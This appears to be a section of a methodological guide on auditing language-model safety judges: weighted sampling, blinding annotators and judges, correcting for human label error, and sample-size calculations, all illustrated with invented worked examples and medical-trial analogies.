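When a judge scores each response, its mistakes are likely to cluster near the threshold, so annotators will find more misses there. Suppose the judge flags scores above 0.5 in the invented experiment's treated arm. Of the 1,640 unflagged responses, 240 score between 0.3 and 0.5, and 120 of these are harmful. The other 1,400 score below 0.3, and 80 are harmful.

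A plain random draw of 200 would take about 29 responses from the band near the threshold and 171 from the rest. The researchers instead take 60 and 140, which gives weights of 4 and 10 respectively. If the sample matches the true proportions, annotators find 30 harmful responses near the threshold and 8 in the rest. The estimated number of misses is 30 × 4 + 8 × 10 = 200, which is correct.

Oversampling near the threshold lowers the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 36 to about 29. A plain draw would need about 280 labels to do as well (arithmetic). But it is easy to oversample too much. If the researchers took 150 of the 200 labels from near the threshold, each of the other 50 labels would represent 28 responses, and the standard error would rise to about 46, which is worse than with no oversampling.

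Dropping the weights can bias the result in either direction:

| How researchers use the 200 unflagged labels | Sensitivity in the treated arm |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for the two bands | 60% |
| One weight of 8.2 for all unflagged responses | 49% |
| No weights for flagged or unflagged responses | 81% |

If all unflagged responses get the same weight, the extra misses from near the threshold count for too much, and the judge looks worse than it is. Using no weights makes the judge look better than it is, because the sample has too few unflagged responses and this shortage has a larger effect than the extra misses.

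The weighted estimate can be valid even if the judge's scores are inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses confidence only to divide the outputs into groups, and random sampling within the groups and weighting make the estimate valid. Inaccurate scores do waste labels, however. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that groups responses by the judge's confidence and allocates labels according to how uncertain each group seems from the judge's own output. An overconfident judge would lead researchers to collect too few labels where the judge is confidently wrong, and the few misses they found there would have very large weights.

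Every group still needs some labels. If the researchers read only the unflagged responses near the threshold, they would find the 120 misses there and estimate the judge's sensitivity at 71%. Weighting could not correct for the other 80 misses, because those responses had no chance of selection.

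## How are annotators kept from knowing the condition, and does it matter?

After sampling, each response has an arm, a judge's verdict, a sampling group and a weight. Annotators should see none of these details, only the response, the request it answers and a written definition of harm. In clinical trials, assessors who know which treatment a patient received tend to rate the new treatment more favourably than assessors who don't, and a few changed ratings can be enough to distort the result.

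### What annotators should not know

The arm is the most important thing to hide, because knowing it can shift the reference labels in one arm only. In the invented experiment, 400 of the treated arm's 500 harmful responses hedge, and the judge flags half of those. Suppose annotators who know the arm give the safety-trained model the benefit of the doubt on a quarter of the hedged responses, half of them flagged and half not. If they labelled every response and made no other mistakes, the audit would find (arithmetic):

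| Treated arm | Annotators don't know the arm | Annotators know the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by reference label | 25% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 60% | 62.5% |
| Judge's specificity | 96% | 93% |
| Fall in harm from the baseline's 30% | 5 points | 10 points |

Changing only 100 of the 4,000 labels has doubled the estimated fall in harm. The judge's error rates barely change, so nobody could spot the problem in the confusion matrix.

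A model's name can also bias labels, because annotators may read a response more charitably if they know it came from a model with a reputation for caution. Names appear in easily overlooked places, such as file paths and responses in which a model introduces itself.

Annotators who see the judge's verdict may accept it, and an explanation gives them a reason to. Suppose annotators in the invented experiment accepted the judge's verdict on half of the responses where they would otherwise have disagreed. The judge's sensitivity would then appear to be 98% in the baseline arm and 77% in the treated arm, a gap of 21 points instead of 35. The distortion is larger in the treated arm because the judge misses more there.

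When Lin and colleagues audited the judge for their SARSteer defence, they hid the model, the defence condition and the judge's verdict from the annotators. In *RobustMAD*, Arunan, Li and colleagues (2026) took a different precaution by validating their judge with experts who had not reviewed its reference answers. Their benchmark asks models about photographs of industrial products, and GPT-5 grades the open-ended answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers that GPT-5 drafted and twelve experts reviewed. To validate the grading, five other experts evaluated a random 5% of the open-ended questions and agreed with GPT-5 93.8% of the time.

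Arunan and colleagues chose different people for this check to limit *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a judgement you have already seen or made. This is sensible, since someone who has approved a reference answer may be inclined to accept a grade based on it. But the new people could still anchor on the grade itself. A high agreement rate is good evidence that a judge is accurate only if people choose their own label before they see the judge's.

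The sampling group can reveal the judge's verdict. If a batch contains only unflagged responses, annotators learn to expect harmless ones and may start to skim. A similar problem arises when reviewers recheck only the responses where the judge and the first annotator disagreed, as in FAR.AI's audit. With two possible labels, any change to the human label makes it match the judge's, so the recheck can only raise agreement. Mixing in responses where the two agreed, without marking them, would let reviewers correct errors in both directions.

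Ideally, annotators also don't know what result the researchers expect. That is often impossible, because many research groups do their own labelling, but hiding the condition still helps when annotators know the hypothesis. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), reviewed trials to find out how much blinding matters. The team blanked out the text, tables and graphs that gave each trial's result before some members of the team rated features of the trial that might explain it.

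### Running the labelling round

One person, the keyholder, prepares the material and does no labeling. The keyholder gives each response a random identifier and stores its arm, model, verdict, sampling group and weight in a separate file, the key. Identifiers that ran in order through one arm and then the other would reveal the arms. Differences in fonts or formatting that came from the software rather than the models would also reveal them, so the keyholder puts every response into the same layout.

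The keyholder then shuffles both arms into a single queue and gives every annotator responses from both. If one person labelled the baseline and another the treated arm, a difference in strictness between the two people would look like a difference between the models. When both arms use the same prompts, the two responses to a prompt should be far apart in the queue, because an annotator who reads them together can guess which came from the more cautious model.

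The researchers write one rubric for all annotators before labelling starts, and it covers predictable hard cases such as partial help with a warning. At least two people label each response independently. They use the rubric to settle disagreements before the researchers open the key that links responses to conditions. If they knew the conditions earlier, they might settle borderline cases in favour of the result they hoped for without noticing it.

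Farahat followed similar rules in his audit of job postings. A person and a language model coded the postings independently and in shuffled order, without seeing the salary, the label under audit or the sampling group, and quoted the phrase that decided each case. The two agreed on 67% to 73% of the postings, and a written rule settled the rest. If a posting didn't mention the work arrangement, they recorded it as undetermined. The quotation rule would suit a safety audit too, because an annotator who has to quote the harmful passage can't rely on a general impression of the response.

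### Showing the request without revealing the arm

Annotators often need to see the request to judge whether a response is harmful. Instructions to heat a mixture slowly and keep stirring are harmless in a recipe but may be dangerous in answer to a question about explosives. When both arms receive the same prompts, showing annotators the prompt doesn't reveal which arm a response came from. This applies to most of Lin and colleagues' experiments, in which each model received the same spoken requests with and without the defence.

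Blinding is difficult when the experiment changes the prompts. If one arm uses plain requests and the other wraps them in a long role-play, anyone who sees a prompt can tell which arm it came from. Researchers can instead show annotators only the plain request, which is identical for both arms. Annotators then judge whether the response is a harmful answer to that request.

This works poorly for responses that make sense only with the full prompt, such as those that stay in character or refer to "the second item on your list". Annotators can label these twice, first with the plain request and then with the full prompt. The researchers keep both labels and report how often they differ in each arm. A large difference in only one arm would mean either that annotators needed the hidden context or that learning the arm changed their judgment, and researchers can't tell which from the two labels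 alone.

### When the response itself reveals the arm

Annotators can tell the condition from the response alone if, for example, safety training has left the model with a stock refusal phrase or a distinctive layout. Medical trials have the same problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials in which supposedly blinded assessors had clearly learned the treatment, for example because its ceramic material showed on X-rays.

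A phrase reveals more about the condition the more its frequency differs between arms. AdaShield, a rival defence to SARSteer, instructs the model to answer "I am sorry" to dangerous requests. We can calculate from Lin and colleagues' published results for the model Qwen2.5-Omni that the share of responses to harmful requests containing a stock refusal phrase was 44% without a defence, 61% with SARSteer and 92% with AdaShield. If an annotator saw equal numbers of defended and undefended responses and guessed "defended" whenever a response contained such a phrase and "undefended" otherwise, they would be right about 59% of the time for SARSteer and 74% for AdaShield, compared with 50% by chance.

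The easiest remedy is masking, or replacing the telltale phrase in both arms with a neutral marker such as "[refusal]". This hides the wording but not the fact that the model refused. Masking can also remove information annotators need. Farahat at first deleted every sentence that mentioned pay, but in 6% to 12% of postings the same sentence also stated that the job was remote. He then masked only the amounts and re-read the affected postings, and four of his labels changed. In a safety audit, masking whole paragraphs of warnings would be a mistake, because they may affect whether a response counts as harmful. But careful masking can work well. Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a study that digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant, and surgeons' ratings remained as reliable and were no harder to make.

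A more thorough remedy is to have a language model rewrite every response in both arms in one neutral style. In Eiras and colleagues' experiment, rewriting left people's labels almost unchanged, but the experiment was small. A rewriting model might also refuse to rewrite some harmful responses or drop the dangerous details. If it did this more often in one arm, it would introduce a new differential error. Annotators would also be labelling text that the judge never read. Researchers who choose this remedy should also have annotators label some of the original responses, to check that the rewriting didn't change the labels.

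Decoys make the telltale feature less informative without changing the text. They are extra responses from outside the experiment that share the feature, such as refusals by other models that use the same phrase. Annotators label them like any others, and the keyholder discards those labels, so decoys add labelling work that produces no usable data. A sample that covers several models has some of the same effect without the extra work. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-Omni refused 92% of harmful requests without any defence, more than Qwen2.5-Omni refused with SARSteer (arithmetic). Their annotators didn't know which model they were reading, so a refusal was only weak evidence of the defence.

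Researchers can mask a fixed phrase that reveals the condition, or use decoys when a distinctive layout reveals it. Rewriting is risky enough to be a last resort. Annotators may still be able to tell the conditions apart with any of these methods, so researchers should measure how well the blinding worked.

### Asking annotators to guess the arm

The usual way to check is to ask annotators which arm they think each response came from, with "don't know" as an option. They should do this only after they have finished all the labelling, because the question would otherwise make them look for clues. *Bang's blinding index*, which the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed for clinical trials in 2004, summarises the guesses separately for each arm:

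blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know"

The index is 1 if every guess is correct, 0 if correct and wrong guesses are equally common, and −1 if every guess is wrong. Suppose annotators in the invented experiment guess the arm of 200 responses from each model:

| | Baseline | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong guess | 60 | 40 |
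| Don't know | 80 | 70 |
| Blinding index | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 95% interval | −0.11 to 0.11 | 0.14 to 0.36 |

For the treated arm, the index is (90 − 40)/200 = 0.25. Annotators recognise some of the treated model's responses, perhaps from its hedging, but do no better than chance on the baseline model's responses. An average over both arms would hide this difference. The intervals are calculated as if the guesses were independent, so they are somewhat too narrow if a few annotators made all the guesses.

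The two values have to be read together, because annotators may favour one answer. Suppose they expect the safety training to work, so they guess "treated" for every response they consider harmless and "baseline" for every harmful one. In the invented experiment, 75% of treated responses and 70% of baseline responses are harmless. The index is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 for the treated arm and 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 for the baseline. The negative baseline value shows that the high treated value comes mostly from annotators guessing "treated" for most responses in both arms. They can hardly tell the arms apart, and their slight success comes from the real difference in harm.

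The index measures whether annotators can identify the arm, but they might identify it and still label fairly. To measure the effect on their labels, researchers can warn annotators that some tags will be wrong, randomly tag a separate set of responses "baseline" or "safety-trained", and compare how often annotators label the responses in each group harmful. Because the tags are random, any difference beyond sampling error comes from what the annotators believed. The warning may make annotators trust the tags less, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of actually knowing the arm.

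### Evidence from clinical trials

Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they divided the odds ratio from the unblinded assessments by the one from the blinded assessments. The average ratio was 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds of failure by 36% on average.

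An exaggeration of that size would matter a great deal in a safety experiment. In the invented experiment, where the true harm rates are 30% and 25%, it would make the treated rate look like about 18%, so a 5-point fall would look like a 12-point fall (arithmetic). But Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against using their average to correct other studies, because the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across trials.

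The total numbers of treatment failures that the assessors counted show where the bias came from:

| | Blinded assessors | Unblinded assessors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | −35% |
| Control | 686 | 563 | −18% |

Unblinded assessors were more lenient with both groups, but about twice as lenient with the new treatment. An annotator who went easy on a safety-trained model would show the same pattern, but with harmful responses instead of treatment failures.

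High agreement between assessors does not protect against bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Removing the bias would have meant changing the ratings of a median of 2.5 patients per trial, or 3% of those assessed, which is far fewer than the number they disagreed on. Disagreements distort a comparison only when they favour one group, and most cancel out.

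The direction of the bias depends on what assessors expect, so researchers can't assume that unblinded labels always favour the treatment. In one eye infection trial that compared a new pill with an intravenous version of the same drug, the unblinded assessors favoured the intravenous control. A red-teamer who is paid to break defences might likewise judge a defended model's borderline responses more harshly than a developer would.

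In every trial, the blinded and unblinded assessments also differed in some other way, although Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear sign that these differences affected the result. Some blinded assessors worked from photographs, while the unblinded ones examined the patient. The outcomes were also mostly matters of judgement. The bias looked larger for the most subjective outcomes (a ratio of 0.55, against 0.93 for moderately subjective ones), but the trend could easily be chance (p = 0.27). If the trend is real, blinding matters most for hedged responses, since a plain refusal leaves little to interpret.

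Knowing the condition might bias hired annotators less than doctors who believe in a treatment, if the annotators have no stake in the result. Researchers who label the responses to their own defence do have a stake. The review found no significant link between the size of the bias and how involved the assessors were in the trial (p = 0.60), but 21 trials are too few to rule one out.

Blinding all annotators from the start takes little more than shuffling a file and keeping a key. The alternative is to let annotators see the arm and have a second group label a small blinded sample as a check. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against the equivalent practice in trials, because such a sample is too small to detect a bias that comes from so few ratings.

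### A blinded and an unblinded reading of the same text

Farahat's evidence from job postings is closer in form to a safety audit, because his readers labelled text. He hid the salary from them because a reader who let a high salary influence the label would have created part of the pay gap under study. Similarly, an annotator in a safety experiment who lets the arm influence a label creates part of the measured difference between arms.

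Farahat discovered the problem by accident. Before he adopted the blind rule, one person had read the first 200 postings with the salary visible. The same person then re-read them with the salary hidden. The reader's labels rose with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible (a slope of 0.14 on the logarithm of pay, against 0.05). Postings the reader called remote only when the salary was visible paid about $110,000 on average, and those called remote only in the blind reading paid about $74,000 (calculated from averages on the logarithmic scale).

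Farahat calls this suggestive but not conclusive. The 95% interval for the difference in slopes, 0.01 to 0.18, barely excludes zero, and the result depends on a single reader. The blind reading also always came second, so practice may explain some of the change. Switching to the blind labels changed his main result modestly, lowering the estimated pay gap for remote jobs by about 0.013, from roughly 0.14 to 0.13.

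The clinical trials and job postings make it likely that knowing the arm would bias labels for harmful responses. But neither involved such labels, so they don't measure how large the bias would be.

### Blinding the judge

The judge can be blinded too. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of attempts to get web content cited in AI-generated answers, recommends hiding the experimental condition from language-model judges and randomising the order in which they see the versions being compared. The survey doesn't test whether an unblinded judge gives different results.

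Farahat tested something similar by running his language-model reader twice on the same postings, with and without the salary. The slopes were almost identical (0.06 and 0.07), so the salary seems not to have affected that model's readings. But a judge might still be influenced by the name of a well-known model or by a note that a response came from a "safety-trained" version.

Blinding a judge takes little work. Researchers remove model names, arm names and any system prompt that differs between arms from the text they send to it. If the judge has already seen this information, they can remove it, rerun the judge on the same responses and count the verdicts that change. They should compare that count with the number that change between two identical runs, since a language model's verdicts can vary by chance. If they adopt the blinded judge's verdicts, they have to recompute the headline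 result and draw the audit sample from the new flagged and unflagged groups.

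## What if the human labels are wrong?

Blinding stops annotators from favouring one arm, but they still make mistakes. These mistakes can make the judge appear much less sensitive in the arm with less harm, even if the annotators and the judge each have the same error rates in both arms.

### How a perfect judge can seem to get worse

Take a second invented example, in which the judge never errs and the annotators have 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both arms. The baseline model's responses are 40% harmful and the treated model's are 5% harmful. Annotators label 2,000 responses from each arm:

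| | Baseline (40% harmful) | Treated (5% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 800 | 100 |
| Truly harmful and labelled harmful | 760 | 95 |
| Truly harmless but labelled harmful | 60 | 95 |
| All labelled harmful | 820 | 190 |
| Labelled harmful and flagged by the judge | 760 | 95 |
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 93% | 50% |

This judge flags every harmful response and no harmless ones, so the audit counts a miss whenever annotators mislabel a harmless response as harmful. In the treated arm, annotators mislabel 5% of the 1,900 harmless responses, or 95, and correctly label 95 harmful ones. Half of the treated arm's "harmful" labels are therefore wrong.

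If the judge also errs, and its errors are unrelated to the annotators', the general formula is:

apparent sensitivity = *q* × true sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × false-alarm rate

Here *q* is the annotators' own precision, the share of their "harmful" labels that are correct:

*q* = prevalence × human sensitivity / (prevalence × human sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × human false-alarm rate)

Because *q* is a precision, it falls as harm becomes rarer. Label errors barely affect the judge's apparent specificity in this example (97% in the baseline arm and 99.7% in the treated arm), because few responses labelled harmless are truly harmful. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same pattern in medicine, where the error in measured specificity grows and the error in measured sensitivity shrinks as prevalence rises. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification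 accuracy metrics* that sensitivity, specificity and J are independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are correct.

A safety treatment is meant to lower prevalence, so a more effective one will make the judge seem worse in the treated arm. Researchers could then wrongly dismiss a real improvement as judge error. In the main invented experiment the distortion is small, because prevalence is 30% in one arm and 25% in the other. With these annotators, the judge's 35-point gap in sensitivity would appear as 33 points. But if the training had cut prevalence to 2% and the judge had 95% sensitivity and specificity in both arms, its apparent sensitivity would work out to 85% in the baseline arm and 30% in the treated arm.

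The standard correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treats the human labels as true, so it doesn't remove this problem. For the 5% arm above, it would return the annotators' figure of 9.5% harmful (190 of 2,000).

### Second labels and expert review

Researchers who can't collect two independent labels for every response should collect them for a random subset of each arm. Two annotators with 95% sensitivity and specificity, whose errors are unrelated, disagree on 9.5% of responses at any prevalence (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If the disagreement rate is clearly higher in one arm, its responses are probably harder to label. Researchers should report this rate for each arm as well as kappa, because kappa changes with prevalence even when the annotators' accuracy doesn't. For these annotators, kappa would be 0.80 at 40% prevalence and 0.45 at 5%.

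Having a second person label each response also reduces labeling errors. If a third person settles every disagreement correctly, the only errors left are those both annotators make, on about 0.25% of responses. The perfect judge's apparent sensitivity in the 5% arm then rises from 50% to 95%. A majority vote among three such annotators would raise it to 88% (calculated).

A language model could supply the second label for less money, but researchers would have to check that it is good enough. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one human label per item with a model's and checking whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. With the paper's default prompting, models passed this test in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Even a model that passes may be a poor choice for auditing another language model, since the two may make the same mistakes.

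When harm is rare, experts can review every "harmful" label with little work. Suppose annotators read all 100 flagged responses in the 5% arm and a random 200 of the 1,900 unflagged ones. They would wrongly label about 10 of the 200 as harmful. Each sampled response represents 9.5 unflagged ones, so these 10 mistakes produce all 95 apparent misses. An expert could correct the mistakes by re-reading the roughly 105 responses that annotators labelled harmful, 95 flagged and 10 unflagged.

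Like the annotators, the expert should see these responses shuffled together and without the judge's verdicts. The expert should also re-read a random sample of responses labelled harmless, because reviewing "harmful" labels alone can only lower the estimate of harm.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) shows how much a review of positives can change. Its judge decided whether a text gave a patient a particular sensitive diagnosis, and a blinded annotator agreed with it on 85% of 300 randomly chosen model outputs. An annotator then reviewed every positive verdict that rested only on symptoms, and overturned 118 of 186 for patients in the evaluation cohort (63%) and 890 of 1,084 for model outputs (82%). These verdicts came from a language model, so the results don't measure how often people err. But the error rate differed by 19 points between the two sets of text,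 and this difference wasn't visible in the overall agreement figure.

### Correcting for known human error

If researchers know how often annotators err, they can correct the judge's error rates without finding the individual mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives the method for correct and incorrect answers, and it works the same way for harm. Within one arm, the responses that the judge flagged satisfy two equations:

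flagged and labelled harmful = human sensitivity × (flagged and truly harmful) + human false-alarm rate × (flagged and truly harmless)

flagged and labelled harmless = (1 − human sensitivity) × (flagged and truly harmful) + (1 − human false-alarm rate) × (flagged and truly harmless)

The paper writes the four human rates as a two-by-two matrix. Researchers know the left-hand sides from the audit, so they can invert the matrix to find the two unknown counts, provided that human sensitivity and the human false-alarm rate differ. The same step applied to the whole arm gives the total number of truly harmful responses. Dividing one result by the other simplifies to:

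sensitivity = (flagged and labelled harmful − *a* × all flagged) / (all labelled harmful − *a* × all responses)

where *a* is the annotators' false-alarm rate. For the 5% arm, this is (95 − 5)/(190 − 100), or 100%, which is correct. Human sensitivity cancels out, so only the annotators' false alarms distort the judge's apparent sensitivity.

Gart and Buck published an equivalent formula for medical tests in 1966. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues tested it in simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (2021). It recovered the true rates when the errors were independent and the reference's error rates were known. They also applied it to a cell test for precancerous changes in patients with HIV, using as the reference a biopsy with an estimated 74% sensitivity and 91% specificity. The correction raised the estimate of the cell test's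 sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

When harm is rare, a small error in the annotators' estimated false-alarm rate can badly distort the correction. If researchers estimate that rate at 4% instead of the true 5%, the perfect judge's corrected sensitivity in the 5% arm is 83%. If they estimate it at 6%, the result is 127%, which is impossible. The same errors move the figure in the 40% arm by only about 2 points (arithmetic). In real data, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues got corrected sensitivities of 104% and 109% for two devices that detect tooth decay, in a sample where about 5% of teeth had it. They advise using other methods when prevalence is below 10%, and many safety treatments are meant to bring harm below that level.

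Researchers usually estimate the human error rates from a set of responses whose labels experts have settled. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes that uncertainty about these rates remains however many responses the annotators go on to label. If each response has only one label and researchers don't know how reliable it is, they generally can't recover the true rates. They also need to check that annotators err equally often in both arms before using one pair of human error rates for both. For a treated arm with very little harm, expert review of every positive is therefore usually safer than the formula.

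### When the judge and the annotators make the same mistakes

The matrix correction assumes that the judge and the annotators err independently, given the true label. Among truly harmful responses, for example, annotators must be equally likely to miss a response whether or not the judge flagged it. This assumption fails if the same surface features cause errors in both. The judge and a tired annotator may both miss a response that opens with a refusal and gives dangerous details six paragraphs later, and both may flag a harmless answer full of chemical names.

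Foody shows how much this matters. His example has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity, and reference labels with 90% of each:

| | True value | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Apparent specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% |

In the last column, every wrong reference label falls on a case that the classifier also got wrong, so those classifier errors count as correct. If errors overlap this way, half the cases are positive, and 30% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that does no better than a coin toss would appear to have 80% sensitivity and specificity (arithmetic).

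Errors that only partly overlap can still distort the estimate considerably. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference test misses half of all infections and never raises a false alarm. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% appears to have a sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, but 96% if the tests have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients.

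If annotators make the same mistakes as the judge, their labels can hide a difference in the judge's error rates between arms. In the main invented experiment, the judge misses 200 hedged responses in the treated arm and 30 in the baseline arm. Suppose annotators also miss half of these in each arm and make no other mistakes. The judge's apparent sensitivity is then 300/400, or 75%, in the treated arm and 570/585, or 97%, in the baseline arm. The measured gap is 22 points, while the true gap is 35 points.

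In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other didn't. A treatment that makes harmful responses look harmless could create the same imbalance between arms. The other simulations found milder bias, but they offer little reassurance here because they compared two tests, not two groups with very different amounts of harm.

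Adding annotators doesn't reveal mistakes they share, because people fooled by the same disguise agree with one another. Statistical models that treat the true labels as unknown can allow for shared errors, but they need further assumptions. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains why, using three tests, which could just as well be a judge and two annotators. The full model has 13 unknowns, but the eight possible combinations of results supply only seven independent proportions, because the eight must sum to one.

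Researchers can instead calculate how far the result could move. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) does this for diagnostic models by finding the best and worst accuracy that a given amount of label error could produce. For Foody's example, apparent sensitivity could be anywhere from 39% to 94% (arithmetic). A range that wide is of little use, so it is better to look directly for the mistakes that the judge and the annotators share. These are among the responses they labeled the same way. An expert with enough time to check the details should re-read two random samples from each arm, one of responses that both labeled harmless and one of responses that both labeled harmful.

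### Responses with more than one defensible label

Some disagreements arise because the rubric can be read in more than one way, not because a label is mistaken. A general explanation of how a poison works, for example, may be harmful on one reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares *forced choice*, in which annotators must choose a single label for such items, with a *response set*, in which they select every label that could reasonably apply.

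Making annotators pick a single label loses information. Suppose 40% of annotators label a response "harmful". They might all think that is the only reasonable label, or only 10% of annotators might think so, while another 30% would accept either label but choose "harmful" when they have to pick one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell annotators how to choose when they find both labels reasonable. The confusion matrix can also record a miss when the judge and the annotators agree about the response. This happens if both would rate either label as reasonable, but the annotators pick "harmful" and the judge picks "harmless" when forced to choose.

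The experiments tested eight commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. The models resolved doubt very differently. On one task, the estimated chance that a model would also accept the positive label after choosing the negative one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The choice of format could also reverse the ranking of judges. For toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced choices. Mistral Small ranked first when response sets were used, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were.

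These results depend partly on simulation. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume a range of values for how often annotators would have accepted both labels. The models are also old. The mechanism doesn't depend on the simulation or on these particular models, but the 30% figure may not be typical.

The paper makes four recommendations. Where possible, the instructions should settle doubtful cases, for example with a clearly defined "maybe" option. Otherwise, researchers should collect response sets and compare how often people and the judge consider each label reasonable. If they already have forced-choice labels, they can collect both formats for a small subset and use it to estimate the rest. In the experiments, collecting both formats for 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. If only forced-choice labels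 are available, researchers should compare the full distribution of labels for each item instead of the majority label. Clear instructions can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In a synthetic experiment, one rating per item with fully specified instructions was as good for selecting judges as three ratings without them.

### When one arm is more ambiguous

Guerdan and colleagues chose among judges and assumed that doubt was equally common across the items in a task. A treatment that replaces open compliance with partial, hedged help breaks that assumption. In the main invented experiment, 400 harmful responses hedge in the treated arm and 60 in the baseline arm. Suppose the rubric leaves half of these open to either label, and the judge flags half of the doubtful ones. The results then depend on how annotators resolve the doubt (arithmetic):

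| | Doubtful responses labelled harmful | Doubtful responses labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, baseline | 30% | 28.5% |
| Harmful, treated | 25% | 15% |
| Fall in harm | 5 points | 13.5 points |
| Judge's sensitivity, baseline and treated | 95% and 60% | 97% and 67% |
| Judge's specificity, baseline and treated | 95% and 96% | 94% and 91% |

The judge measured a fall of 14 points. That is almost three times the fall under one reading of the rubric and nearly equal to the fall under the other, so the size of the judge's error depends on what counts as harm. More labels can't settle that question, so researchers should define harm in the rubric, based on what they want to prevent.

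If annotators can't agree on a rule, they can use a third label for responses where either answer is defensible. Researchers can then report the share of such responses in each arm and calculate the effect under each answer. Leaving these responses out can bias the comparison. In this example, it would remove 200 responses from the treated arm but only 30 from the baseline arm, and harm would appear to fall by 12 points.

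## How many labels does it take to detect a difference in error rates?

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how small a gap in error rates the researchers want to detect and on how common harm is in each arm. They should calculate this number before labelling starts, because an audit that is too small will usually find no significant gap even if there is one.

### The sample-size formula

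Suppose annotators label a random sample from each arm, and the judge's sensitivity is p₁ in the baseline arm and p₂ in the treated arm. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of truly harmful responses that each arm's sample needs:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no gap, 5% of audits would wrongly report one. The 0.842 sets the *power* at 80%, so 80% of audits would detect a gap of this size.

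| Sensitivities compared | Harmful responses per arm | Random labels per arm, 30% prevalence | Random labels per arm, 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 22 | 74 | 440 |
| 90% and 70% | 62 | 207 | 1,240 |
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 664 | 3,980 |
| 95% and 90% | 435 | 1,450 | 8,700 |

The 35-point gap in the invented experiment is easy to detect. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about nine times as many harmful responses, or 199 per arm. If only 5% of responses are harmful, annotators must read 3,980 random responses per arm to find that many. An experiment with 2,000 responses per arm would contain only 100 harmful ones in each. The researchers would have to collect more responses from the model, which is usually cheap, and pay people to read them, which is expensive.

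Comparing two unknown rates also takes far more data than comparing one rate with a fixed standard. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker whose jailbreak has a true success rate of 85% needs 103 attempts to confirm that it works more than 75% of the time, using a one-sided test with the same significance level and power. Detecting a difference between 75% in one arm and 85% in the other takes 250 per arm (arithmetic).

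Researchers can halve the labelling by auditing one arm and assuming that its error rates hold in both. One estimator in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* does this by using human labels for Qwen 2.5 7B to estimate the judge's error rates on both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B, as a team might if it had labelled an old model and had no budget to label the new one. Another estimator in the comparison uses twice as many labels and estimates the error rates separately for each model. The first can't detect a difference in error rates because it has no human labels for Gemma.

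The same formula works for specificity, with harmless responses in place of harmful ones. Comparing specificity usually takes fewer labels because most responses are harmless. At 5% prevalence, detecting a difference between 95% and 90% requires labeling 458 randomly sampled responses per arm for specificity and 8,700 for sensitivity.

When harm is rare, even a one-point gap in false-alarm rate matters. Detecting a difference between 5% and 4% would take about 6,700 harmless responses per condition.

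### What sampling by verdict changes

In the audit of 800 labels from the invented experiment, annotators read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses from each arm. They found 182 harmful responses in the baseline arm and 191 in the treated arm. If they had labeled 400 random responses per arm instead, they would have found about 120 and 100. Putting the larger numbers into the formula above would be a mistake, because most of the harmful responses came from the flagged groups. Sensitivity also depends on the number of misses, and the annotators found only 4 in the baseline arm and 24 in the treated arm.

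The *delta method*, which approximates the uncertainty of a ratio from the uncertainty of its parts, gives the correct standard error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses it for a model's corrected accuracy. For the sensitivity in one arm, it works out to:

standard error = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) × √[(1 − *a*)/(*a* × flagged labels) + (1 − *b*)/(*b* × unflagged labels)]

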